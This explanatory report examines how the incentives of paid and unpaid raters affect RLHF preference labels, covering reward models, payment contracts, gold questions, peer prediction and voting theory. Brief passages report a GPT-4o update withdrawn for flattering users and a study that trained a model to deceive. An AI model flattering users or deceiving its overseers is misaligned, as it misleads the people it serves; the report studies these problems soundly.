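# How Rater Incentives Shape the Quality and Slant of Human Feedback

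## How human ratings train AI models, and who supplies them

In AI training, human feedback means people's recorded judgments of a model's answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then use human feedback to push it towards answers that people rate highly, most often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who supply the judgments are called raters, and they include both lawyers paid by the hour and chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button. Raters have their own reasons for taking part, for trying hard or not, and for favouring one answer over another. Those reasons affect the feedback, and a model can learn their effects along with the judgments.

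### From a rating to a model's behaviour

Suppose someone asks a model to explain a clause in a tenancy agreement. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers ask for a choice because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write a good one themselves, as Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. But the label only ranks one answer above the other, and the rater has to pick one even if both misread the clause.

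Developers next fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

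Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores of the two answers. The right-hand side uses the logistic function to convert the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0.

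Each label then adjusts the scores. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B, so the label for B leads to a much larger correction. The calculation is the same whether the rater chose B after reading carefully or in a hurry.

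In the last step, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-documented early case, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored those answers in place of the raters, so any pattern it had learned from their rankings also applied to requests that none of them had seen.

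Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method alongside the older one. It still relies on the labels as evidence of what people want, and those labels have to capture many things at once. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a reward model combines into one number, including honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

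### Who gives the feedback

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Ouyang and colleagues chose them using a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. They trained the team, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Few sources of feedback in 2026 resemble that team. The paid work has grown into an industry that strongly favours professional expertise, and many people now give feedback without pay.

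**Crowdworkers** do small paid tasks through an open online marketplace, usually without special expertise. The best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which for 21 years paid people a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The customer wrote the task, set the time limit and decided whether to accept the work. Amazon Mechanical Turk told workers that it had no part in that decision, and that returning a task unfinished would not hurt their rating. Under a policy restated in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), work was approved automatically if the customer did nothing for 30 days, so a careless answer paid as much as a careful one when the customer didn't check it.

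Amazon shut the marketplace for good on September 30, 2026, citing only an assessment of its programs. Crowdwork continues on other marketplaces such as Prolific, which lets customers reject work that fails attention checks and offers separate pools of "AI Taskers" and "Domain Experts" besides its general crowd of more than 200,000. In its September 2026 system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and probe its models for bad behaviour.

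**Expert contractors** bring professional or subject knowledge, and usually reach the AI developer through a data company. One of the largest is Mercor, in San Francisco. An AI system interviews applicants, and staff review the interviews. Those accepted use a detailed rubric to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* Mercor advertised an average of $86 an hour at the time, with postings ranging from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. By October, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to ordinary earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors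 a total of more than $4 million a day, which averages more than $130 each a day.

The AI developer and the data company agree on the instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases. The work is checked partly by the batch. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and costing about $500,000 at the small end. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Contractors have no set hours; some work ten a week and others forty or more. They can stop when they like, but projects last only weeks or months, and the income ends with the project.

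The demand has remade other businesses. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put its annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. The "expert" label is applied loosely. One Mercor contractor in Angelo's article, who had a background in news and social-media marketing, transcribed what happened in videos and rated the quality of AI-generated ones.

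**Volunteers** contribute judgments unpaid and by choice. In citizen science they classify galaxies or animals for researchers, who write the instructions and usually compare several people's answers. Wikipedia's volunteers write most of their own rules and check one another's work. The closest equivalent in AI is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. In return they get free use of the models and a small influence on a widely followed ranking. Nobody tells them what "better" should mean, and they can leave at any time. Their votes make money for other people. Lambert notes that Arena reached an annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

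**End users** leave feedback while using a product for their own purposes. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. They gain little, perhaps a better answer next time or the relief of complaining. They have no instructions beyond the label on the button, no one checks whether their ratings are fair, and they can ignore the button, as most presumably do. Lambert distinguishes products that train on this feedback from products that only use it to compare models, and cites image generators such as Midjourney, where the picture a user selects becomes training data. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data in an update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users.

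There is no public data on how much of a current model's behaviour comes from each of these groups. Developers also use AI models to generate preference labels, and in mathematics a program can often check the answer without a rater. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

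### How incentives reach the label

*Effort* is the care a rater puts into each judgment. Reading two long answers and looking up a doubtful claim takes minutes, so raters paid by the item have an incentive to click without reading unless somebody checks their work. In Liu and colleagues' model, raters' labels follow their real preferences when they attend to an item and are random when they don't. Employers in other kinds of data work catch inattentive raters with gold questions, which are items with a known answer mixed in among the rest. These work well for questions like "Is there a cat in this picture?" but badly for preferences, because two honest people can disagree about which of two poems is better, and there is no true label to check their answers against.

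*Strategic reporting* means giving a rating other than one's true judgment in order to change the result or the payment. Examples include an enthusiast who recognises the style of a favourite company's model and votes for it regardless, and a contractor who marks down a good answer because the reviewer is known to dislike long ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish strategic reporting from low effort because it pushes ratings in a particular direction, whereas carelessness produces random errors.

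*Fatigue* is the decline in a rater's attention or consistency as the work goes on. It can look like low effort, but a tired rater may be trying as hard as ever. Pay by the task and tight deadlines both encourage raters to keep working past the point where they judge well.

*Self-selection* begins before anyone rates anything, because people decide for themselves whether to take part. They also decide which items to rate and when to stop. Because people who answer differ from those who don't, a collection of ratings can misrepresent the people who will use the model even if every rating is careful and sincere.

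### Noise and slant

Errors in feedback do different damage depending on whether they point the same way. *Noise* is error with no consistent direction. If a bathroom scale reads a little high some days and a little low on others, a month of readings will average out close to the right weight. *Slant* is error or selection that consistently pushes one way. A hotel that asks for reviews only from guests who have just praised their stay will collect a slanted set, and gathering a thousand more the same way will not correct the average.

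Noise in the ratings weakens the signal a reward model learns from, but collecting more labels, or having several raters judge each item, can restore much of it. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove slant, and the reward model cannot distinguish slant from a value that people actually hold. If raters in a hurry tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model learns to favor length. Lambert lists several such biases that pass from preference data into models: a preference for length or for particular formatting, too much weight on how an answer opens, and a liking for agreement. The liking for agreement, which few instruction documents are likely to forbid, contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

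Strategic reporting and self-selection mostly produce slant, while low effort and fatigue can produce either noise or slant. Careless raters add noise if they choose at random, but slant if they use a shortcut that favors one kind of answer. Measured error rates do not show which kind of error is present. Liu and colleagues cite rates of preference noise above 20% in many datasets, but where no true label exists, some of this apparent noise may be honest disagreement.

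### Why a difference between groups is not the effect of pay

Comparing the quality of labels from different sources doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the sources differ in nearly everything else too. An attorney paid $400 an hour and an unpaid chatbot user also differ in what they know, what instructions they have and what they are looking at. If the attorney's labels are better, the reason might be legal training, the rubric, or that a brief is easier to grade than a joke. Lambert's list of open questions in the field includes whether labels collected in a workplace apply to end users, how paid raters differ from volunteers, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

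In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters from the same vendors, this time without the screening test. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. This does not necessarily mean that screening made raters worse, because people can agree by sharing a shortcut rather than by being accurate, and the test had favoured raters alert to differences in what people want.

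Instructions can change labels just as much, even when the raters stay the same. The InstructGPT researchers told their raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Given a dangerous request with one helpful answer and one refusal, the same rater on the same pay could correctly choose the helpful answer under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. To isolate the effect of pay, a researcher has to give similar raters the same items and instructions, and randomly assign their pay terms.

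## Theory of effort: paying for judgments that cannot be checked

Rating carefully takes effort from the rater and benefits the company training the model, but the company sees only the rater's click, not the effort behind it. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Liu and colleagues analyse it with a principal-agent model, the standard economic account of an employer (the principal) who hires someone (the agent) but can't watch them work.

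### The rater's choice

In the model, the company offers a contract and the rater then chooses an attention rate, η (eta). An η of 0.6 means the rater attends properly to 60% of the items. Attention takes effort, and each increase in η takes more effort than the last, so going from 95% to 96% is harder than going from 50% to 51%. The rater's payoff is the value of the pay minus this effort, and the company's payoff is the value of good labels minus the pay. The rater accepts the job only if it is better than the alternatives, and then picks the η with the highest payoff.

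Under flat pay, that η is zero, because attention takes effort and earns no extra pay. Real raters on flat pay usually do better, since they also take pride in their work and may want another contract. The model leaves out these motives to isolate the effect of money.

The benchmark is a company that can see η and write it into the contract. Even this company wouldn't demand full attention. With the cost and value curves that Liu and colleagues use in one set of simulations, the best η is about 94%, because raising it further would burden the rater more than it would benefit the company. A real company can only base pay on a sample of labels that it has checked, so it does worse than the benchmark. How much worse depends on the check and the contract.

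### When carelessness becomes slant

Liu and colleagues assume that a rater who isn't attending flips a coin. If p is the share of careful raters who would prefer answer A, then:

P(label favours A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If p = 0.8 and η = 0.6, the attentive 60% of labels contribute 0.48 and the coin flips contribute 0.20, so A wins 68% of the time instead of 80%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. A still comes out ahead at any η above zero, because this noise pulls the result towards 50% but never past it. More labels make A's win more certain, but they don't restore the full lead unless the company knows η and can correct for it.

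Now suppose that inattentive raters pick the longer answer, which takes one glance, instead of flipping a coin, and that A is the shorter answer. The careless 40% of labels then all go to B. A wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time, so most labels now favor B, and a reward model trained on them learns that B is slightly better. When A is the longer answer, it wins 88% of the time, which overstates its lead.

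The raters put in as much effort as the coin-flippers did, and the results differ only because the raters share a shortcut. Close calls are the most likely to be reversed. With p = 0.8, the majority reverses once η falls below about 63%, but with p = 0.6 it reverses below about 83%, so the majority would still be wrong if raters attended to four items in five.

### Ways of checking a rater

Companies in the industry usually check raters through expert review, in which a senior person labels a random sample of a rater's items and the company counts how often the two agree. Honest disagreement makes this check much weaker. Suppose careful raters split 80–20 on every pair, and the expert's choices split the same way. A rater who judges every item carefully then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who judges 60% of items carefully and guesses at random on the rest agrees about 61%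 of the time. The company would need about 475 checked labels to tell these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

The number of labels needed is not much lower on real data. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels per rater even an ideal test would need if it could use the true split of opinion on every pair. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, it would need between 100 and 500. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If each rater labels 1,000 items a week and the company assesses raters weekly, experts have to review a few hundred items per rater each week. With that much expert review, the company could simply have the experts do the labelling, though someone would still have to check their work.

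Liu and colleagues propose checking self-consistency instead. The company slips some items into the work twice and counts how often the rater gives the same label both times. Each rater is compared only with themselves, so those with unusual tastes are not penalized. The chance of a match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ measures how often careful raters contradict themselves. At δ = 0.02, the value in the paper's main simulations, an always-attentive rater matches 99% of the time and the 60% rater about 79%. About 22 repeated items are enough to tell them apart.

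That large advantage depends on careful raters being as consistent as the simulated ones, which can be checked only by measuring repeated ratings. It also depends on inattentive raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time a question is repeated, and so will pass every repeat without reading the answers.

Gold questions, which have known answers, can catch that rater. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for choosing them when most of the work has no right answer. Almost any careful rater should give the same answer to a gold question, because a rater who fails one that splits opinion may only have unusual taste. Gold questions should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will recognize them and be careful only on those.

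To find such items, the researchers used an existing reward model to pick the pairs where its prediction was most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that people then filter the candidates, and that a company use between a few dozen and a hundred, since raters can learn to recognise a small set. Human filtering is needed because a reward model that has learned to favour length will be most certain about some pairs because one response is longer. If a company used those pairs as gold questions, it would pay raters for favouring length too.

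The table gives the pass rates for three raters under each check, assuming that careful raters split 80–20 on ordinary pairs, that the answers to gold questions are certain, and that the longer answer is better half the time.

| Check | Always attends | Attends to 60%, otherwise flips a coin | Never reads, always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 68% | 61% | 50% |
| Gold questions | 100% | 80% | 50% |
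| Repeated items | 99% | 79% | 100% |

Repeated items and gold questions are about equally good at catching raters who answer at random. Only gold questions catch raters who pick the longer answer as a shortcut, and only if the company includes enough questions on which the shorter answer is plainly right.

### An experiment with gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their criteria on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Each rater saw nine pairs of answers to sensitive or dangerous requests and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, which the reward model had rated as near certain. For 45 raters, these looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw them labeled as attention checks, with instructions to select a particular answer, as is common in surveys. Everyone received a base payment, and raters who got both gold questions right earned a bonus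 of half that amount.

The researchers looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs, which they had also chosen for their fairly clear answers. Among raters given the ordinary-looking gold questions, those who passed scored 92.2% on the other pairs and those who failed scored 81.1%, a gap of 11.1 points. With the labelled attention checks, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7.0 points. So the ordinary-looking questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones somewhat better, as the second criterion predicts.

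The experiment shows how well each kind of question sorts raters who are already doing the job. It does not show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because both groups could earn it. Even the evidence on sorting is thin, since each rater had only seven scored items, and with 45 raters in a group a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. All the pairs were also easy by the standards of preference data, where many comparisons are close.

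### Bonuses and proportional pay

Once a company has a check, it has to turn the results into money. In a *binary contract*, the rater gets a base payment plus a bonus if enough of the monitored labels pass. In a *linear contract*, pay rises in proportion to the share that pass. Liu and colleagues compare the two by their shortfall, meaning how much worse off the company is than if it could see η directly:

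Binary contract: Θ(1/√(I n log n))

Linear contract: Θ(1/(I n))

Here n is the number of monitored labels, and Θ means that for large n the shortfall shrinks at this rate, up to a constant factor. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about the rater's attention. Under the assumptions in the table, and with attention near the ideal 94%, I is about 0.15 for an expert-reviewed label and about 6.3 for a repeated item. A repeat therefore gives more than 40 times as much information as an expert review, provided that careless raters do choose labels as if by coin flip.

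The rates matter most to a company deciding whether to pay for more checking. Increasing the number of monitored labels from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its original size under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. With 10,000 labels, the shortfall is a hundredth of its original size under linear pay and about a fourteenth under a bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate. Their result concerns large samples, though, and doesn't show which contract is better for a rater with 20 monitored items.

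Bonuses lag behind linear pay because of how raters respond to a pass mark. A rater who is comfortably above the mark gains nothing from extra attention, and so eases off until the risk of failing starts to matter. A more accurate test lets the rater safely work closer to the mark. As a result, even a good rater has some chance of failing by bad luck, and that chance falls only slowly as the sample grows. Most people dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it, and the extra pay accounts for most of the shortfall. Under linear pay, each monitored label changes the total by the same small amount, so luck averages out faster.

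This argument assumes that raters dislike risk. If they cared only about their average pay, a linear contract with high enough stakes would reach the benchmark with a single monitored label, though such stakes could mean fining raters who failed. Risk aversion seems more realistic, particularly for people who depend on the income. Bonuses do have one advantage over linear pay. As Liu and colleagues point out in their gold-question paper, a pass mark keeps the rater's effort close to a level the company has chosen, which linear pay does not guarantee. Only field experiments can show how strongly real raters respond to either kind of pay.

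Both contracts also share a weakness that the model leaves out. The model assumes that raters choose how hard to look and then report what they see, but real raters can also choose what to report. Suppose a careful rater prefers B on a pair where the expert has an 80% chance of choosing A. The rater's honest label then has only a 20% chance of passing. If pay depends on agreeing with the expert, the rater earns more by learning and reporting the expert's taste than by reporting their own.

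### Paying raters for predicting one another

When a company has neither experts nor known answers, it can still compare raters with each other. The obvious method, paying them to agree, goes wrong in the same way. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show this with a small example. A product is equally likely to be good or poor. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If she is paid a dollar for matching the next buyer's report, she earns an average of 46 cents by reporting honestly and 54 cents by falsely reporting a good experience. Every buyer with a bad experience has the same incentive, so the bad reports disappear.

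Miller and colleagues propose a method called peer prediction, which pays a buyer according to how well her report predicts the next buyer's. The company uses her report to calculate the probability of each possible next report, then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that arrives. If she honestly reports a bad experience, the company predicts a 54% chance that the next report will be good. If she falsely reports a good one, it predicts 71%, which she knows is too high. Her expected score is −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying. The company can add a constant to the scores so that no buyer ends up owing money, and it can multiply them to increase the six-cent advantage of honesty.

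Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no buyer gains by changing their behaviour if the others don't change theirs. But it isn't the only one. If every buyer always reports a good experience, each scores −0.34, which is higher than the honest average of −0.63, and nobody has to try the product.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) rewards minority opinions more directly. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. Suppose people predict on average that 20% will choose B, and 30% actually do. Choosing B then scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and choosing A scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, even though 70% chose A. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because someone who prefers B has evidence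 that the others lack, their own preference, and so should expect B to be more popular than the group predicts.

The method has had some success with surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items didn't exist. Claiming to know a nonexistent item lowered people's scores heavily, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful. The method is harder to apply to preference labelling because its theoretical guarantee needs a very large number of people to answer each question, and a company usually buys one or a few labels per pair.

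Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment rule for judgments that cannot be checked, where each item has few raters and each rater handles many items. A rater earns 1 for agreeing with another rater on a shared item, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label on other items. Two raters who approve everything always agree, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Raters who choose labels by coin flip also earn nothing on average. If both raters work carefully and are right 80% of the time, and the two labels are equally common, they agree 68% of the time against 50% by chance, so each earns 0.18 per item on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more.

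### When the shortcut pays best

The proof depends on raters having no information except what they learn from careful inspection. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that this is rarely true. All the students marking a classmate's essay can see its length, layout and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

If raters see answer pairs in random left-right order and all pick the longer answer, they agree every time. The longer answer is on the left half the time, so their expected agreement is only 50%, and each earns 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Careful raters earn 0.18. The rule removes the reward for always reporting the same side, but it pays almost three times as much for a shared shortcut as for honest work.

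Gao and colleagues prove that if a payment rule uses only the raters' reports, and the company doesn't already know how those reports should be distributed, the rule can't guarantee that careful honesty is always the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. Such a rule can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. They also describe the evidence from laboratory tests of peer prediction as mixed. People reported truthfully in several studies but settled on uninformative answers in another.

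Gao and colleagues propose a simpler alternative. With some probability, a trusted evaluator such as a teaching assistant also marks the item, and the rater's pay depends on agreeing with that mark. Otherwise the rater gets a fixed amount. Honest effort is then the best choice whatever the other raters do, as long as the chance of a check is high enough. Gao and colleagues compared this with schemes that combine trusted checks with peer prediction, and found that the simple version requires fewer checks under a condition that held for every applicable scheme they knew of. They report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as too wasteful at the scale that strong incentives require. They may be right about the cost, but if a company does no checking, raters still earn the most by all taking the same shortcut.

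### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to AI models themselves. Several models answered the same question, and a separate model estimated how likely one model's answer was, both with and without seeing another's. An answer scored well if seeing it made the others easier to predict. The researchers deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the model doing the predicting had only 135 million parameters. Having an AI judge grade the answers directly worked less well, and such judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

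These results are about answers that are true or false, where careful models can converge on the correct answer. They provide little evidence about human raters, who may not respond to a payment formula as a model responds to training. Gao and colleagues' objection also applies here, because models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, and a shared mistake also helps to predict their answers.

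### When raters honestly disagree

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires each item to have a hidden true answer that careful raters are more likely than not to find. Preferences often have no such answer. Suppose 80% of raters like concise answers, 20% like detailed ones, and all of them read carefully and report honestly. On pairs where the two tastes conflict, a rater who likes detail agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 20% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and so earns −0.30. A rater who likes concision earns +0.30. Raters in the minority would earn more by answering at random, and more still by reporting the opposite of what they think. Whether they adapt or quit, the labels show more agreement than there was among the original raters, and a reward model trained on them learns a slant that the payment rule produced.

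The same difficulty affects the trusted evaluator, the expert reviewer and any gold question that isn't close to unanimous, because each makes one person's taste the standard. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge the limit, noting that peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum were meant for settings without a true answer, where an honest person may well be in the minority.

Those methods also rely on strong assumptions. Miller and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that any two people who try the same product have the same chance of liking it. If tastes differ between groups, a "bad" report from one group predicts something different from a "bad" report from another, and a company that ignores the difference will miscalculate the scores. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic. They prove that honesty remains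 approximately the best policy without it if the pools of participants and predictors are large and varied enough and drawn from the same population, but a company with two raters per pair has no such pools.

Even raters with similar tastes disagree about close calls, and their labels are less precise than their judgments. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines raters who form a fine-grained opinion, such as 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but can report only "high" or "low". Payment rules that reward honesty when raters perceive just two levels generally fail to do so when raters perceive more, because a rater near the dividing line may expect most others to fall on the other side. A rater who finds answer A very slightly better is in that position, and many pairs in preference datasets are that close.

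Self-consistency is the only one of these checks that doesn't penalize raters for honest minority views, since a rater who likes detailed answers will like them the second time too. But a rater who always applies the same lazy rule will also pass it perfectly. To preserve real disagreement and still catch shortcuts, a company would have to combine repeated items with a few gold questions on which the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer, and pay nothing for agreement with other raters on the remaining items.

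## Raters who try to steer the result: voting theory and public leaderboards

Some raters click without reading because they want to finish sooner and don't care which answer wins. Others may read both answers carefully and still record a false preference, because they want the finished model to be bolder or a favourite company to rank first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers separately. A bonus for passing attention checks may get a careless rater to read, but a rater who wants to steer the model will pass almost any such check anyway and may be happy to work for nothing.

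A rater reports strategically only if they give a false answer, whether to earn better pay or to change the model. Someone who strongly dislikes cautious models and says so is reporting honestly, even if the developer has hired too many people like them.

### Means, medians and exaggeration

Suppose five raters score how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their honest scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 10. If the two who want less caution than 5 then report 0 and the two who want more report 10, the mean returns to 5, and no rater can gain by changing their score again. But the developer now sees 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and would think the group is more divided than it is.

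A rater gains nothing by exaggerating if the developer uses the median, the middle score when all five are in order. Whether the fifth rater reports 8 or 10, the median is 5. This rater can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which pulls it further from what they want. Economists call the median *strategyproof* because no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report.

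Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a similar example and add that the median resists manipulation as long as raters only want the result to be as close as possible to the score they prefer. Suppose the fifth rater likes 8 best but thinks half-measures are worst, and so would rather have 4 than 5. That rater can lower the median to 4 by reporting 0. Raters can also manipulate the median by creating extra accounts. If the same rater signs up twice more and reports 10 each time, the median of the seven scores is 6.

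Even when everyone is honest, the median loses information because it ignores how far dissenting ratings are from it. If three raters choose 6 and two choose 0, the median is 6 and the mean is 3.6. The median would still be 6 if the two dissenters had chosen 5.

### Why no voting rule is safe in general

Most choices about a model, unlike how cautious it should be, can't be placed on a single scale. Suppose voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately proved that any rule that picks a winner without using chance must then either always follow the same voter or sometimes reward a voter for lying. The theorem doesn't show how often a voter can gain by lying, or how much.

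Voters have no reason to vote strategically between two options, because voting for the one they like less can only hurt them. A preference label is also a choice between two answers, but raters may still gain from a false one, because the reward model combines labels from many pairs into one set of scores, and a false label about one pair can affect the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to people with different tastes amounts to using the *Borda count*, which gives each voter's last choice 0 points, the next 1, and so on up the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that the Borda count is well known for being easy to manipulate.

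For example, suppose five raters compare three styles of answer, and a style gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another. Three raters like A best, then B, then C. The other two like B best, then C, then A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If two of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 5 points and A wins with 6, even though those two raters answered every comparison involving A honestly.

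### What one strategic rater can do to a model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a rater can manipulate two training methods designed for raters with different tastes. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the raters' average satisfaction, using cautious estimates of what each one wants. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

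Their counterexample for the first method needs only two raters. Suppose one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each, or 1 in total, and B is worth 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears worthless to that rater and is worth 0.5 in total, while B is still worth 0.75. The model switches to B, which raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF in a slightly different example.

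In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make Pessimistic Social Welfare choose an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. The rater falsely claims an intense preference for a feature that nobody cares about but that belongs to the answer they slightly prefer. The proof relies on an extreme case in which all the other raters have mild preferences, so one person who claims the strongest preference the method allows can outweigh them all. A lower limit on the strength of any one rater's preference would block this particular lie.

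Ruling out manipulation altogether can also leave raters much less satisfied with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of raters, or a fifth with five raters. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and a later extension to rules that use chance, which together imply that a strategyproof method must either follow one rater, possibly chosen at random, or limit the outcome to two fixed options. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite answer, but all five have the same close second choice. Following any one rater would please only that rater, even though the shared second choice would nearly satisfy all five.

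To get better results, their remedy leaves raters a small incentive to lie. The developer first estimates each rater's preferences from that rater's labels alone. For each feature of an answer, such as length or warmth, the developer then takes the median of the weights that the raters seem to give it. Because these estimates are uncertain, a range of medians is plausible, and the developer trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable one.

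Lying can still pay a little, because errors in the estimates can distort the median. The limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels halve it. The cost of the remedy is a loss of satisfaction compared with the best possible model. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the loss is at most:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimating each rater's preferences from limited data. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater also labels 16 times as many pairs. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss.

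These guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that the developer knows which features matter and can build a model with any combination of them. If warmer answers are always longer, a rater may gain by misreporting their preference about one feature to influence the other. The first term also shrinks only if the median opinion approaches the average. If 60% of raters slightly like jokes and 40% hate them, the median opinion remains slightly favorable however many raters the developer adds.

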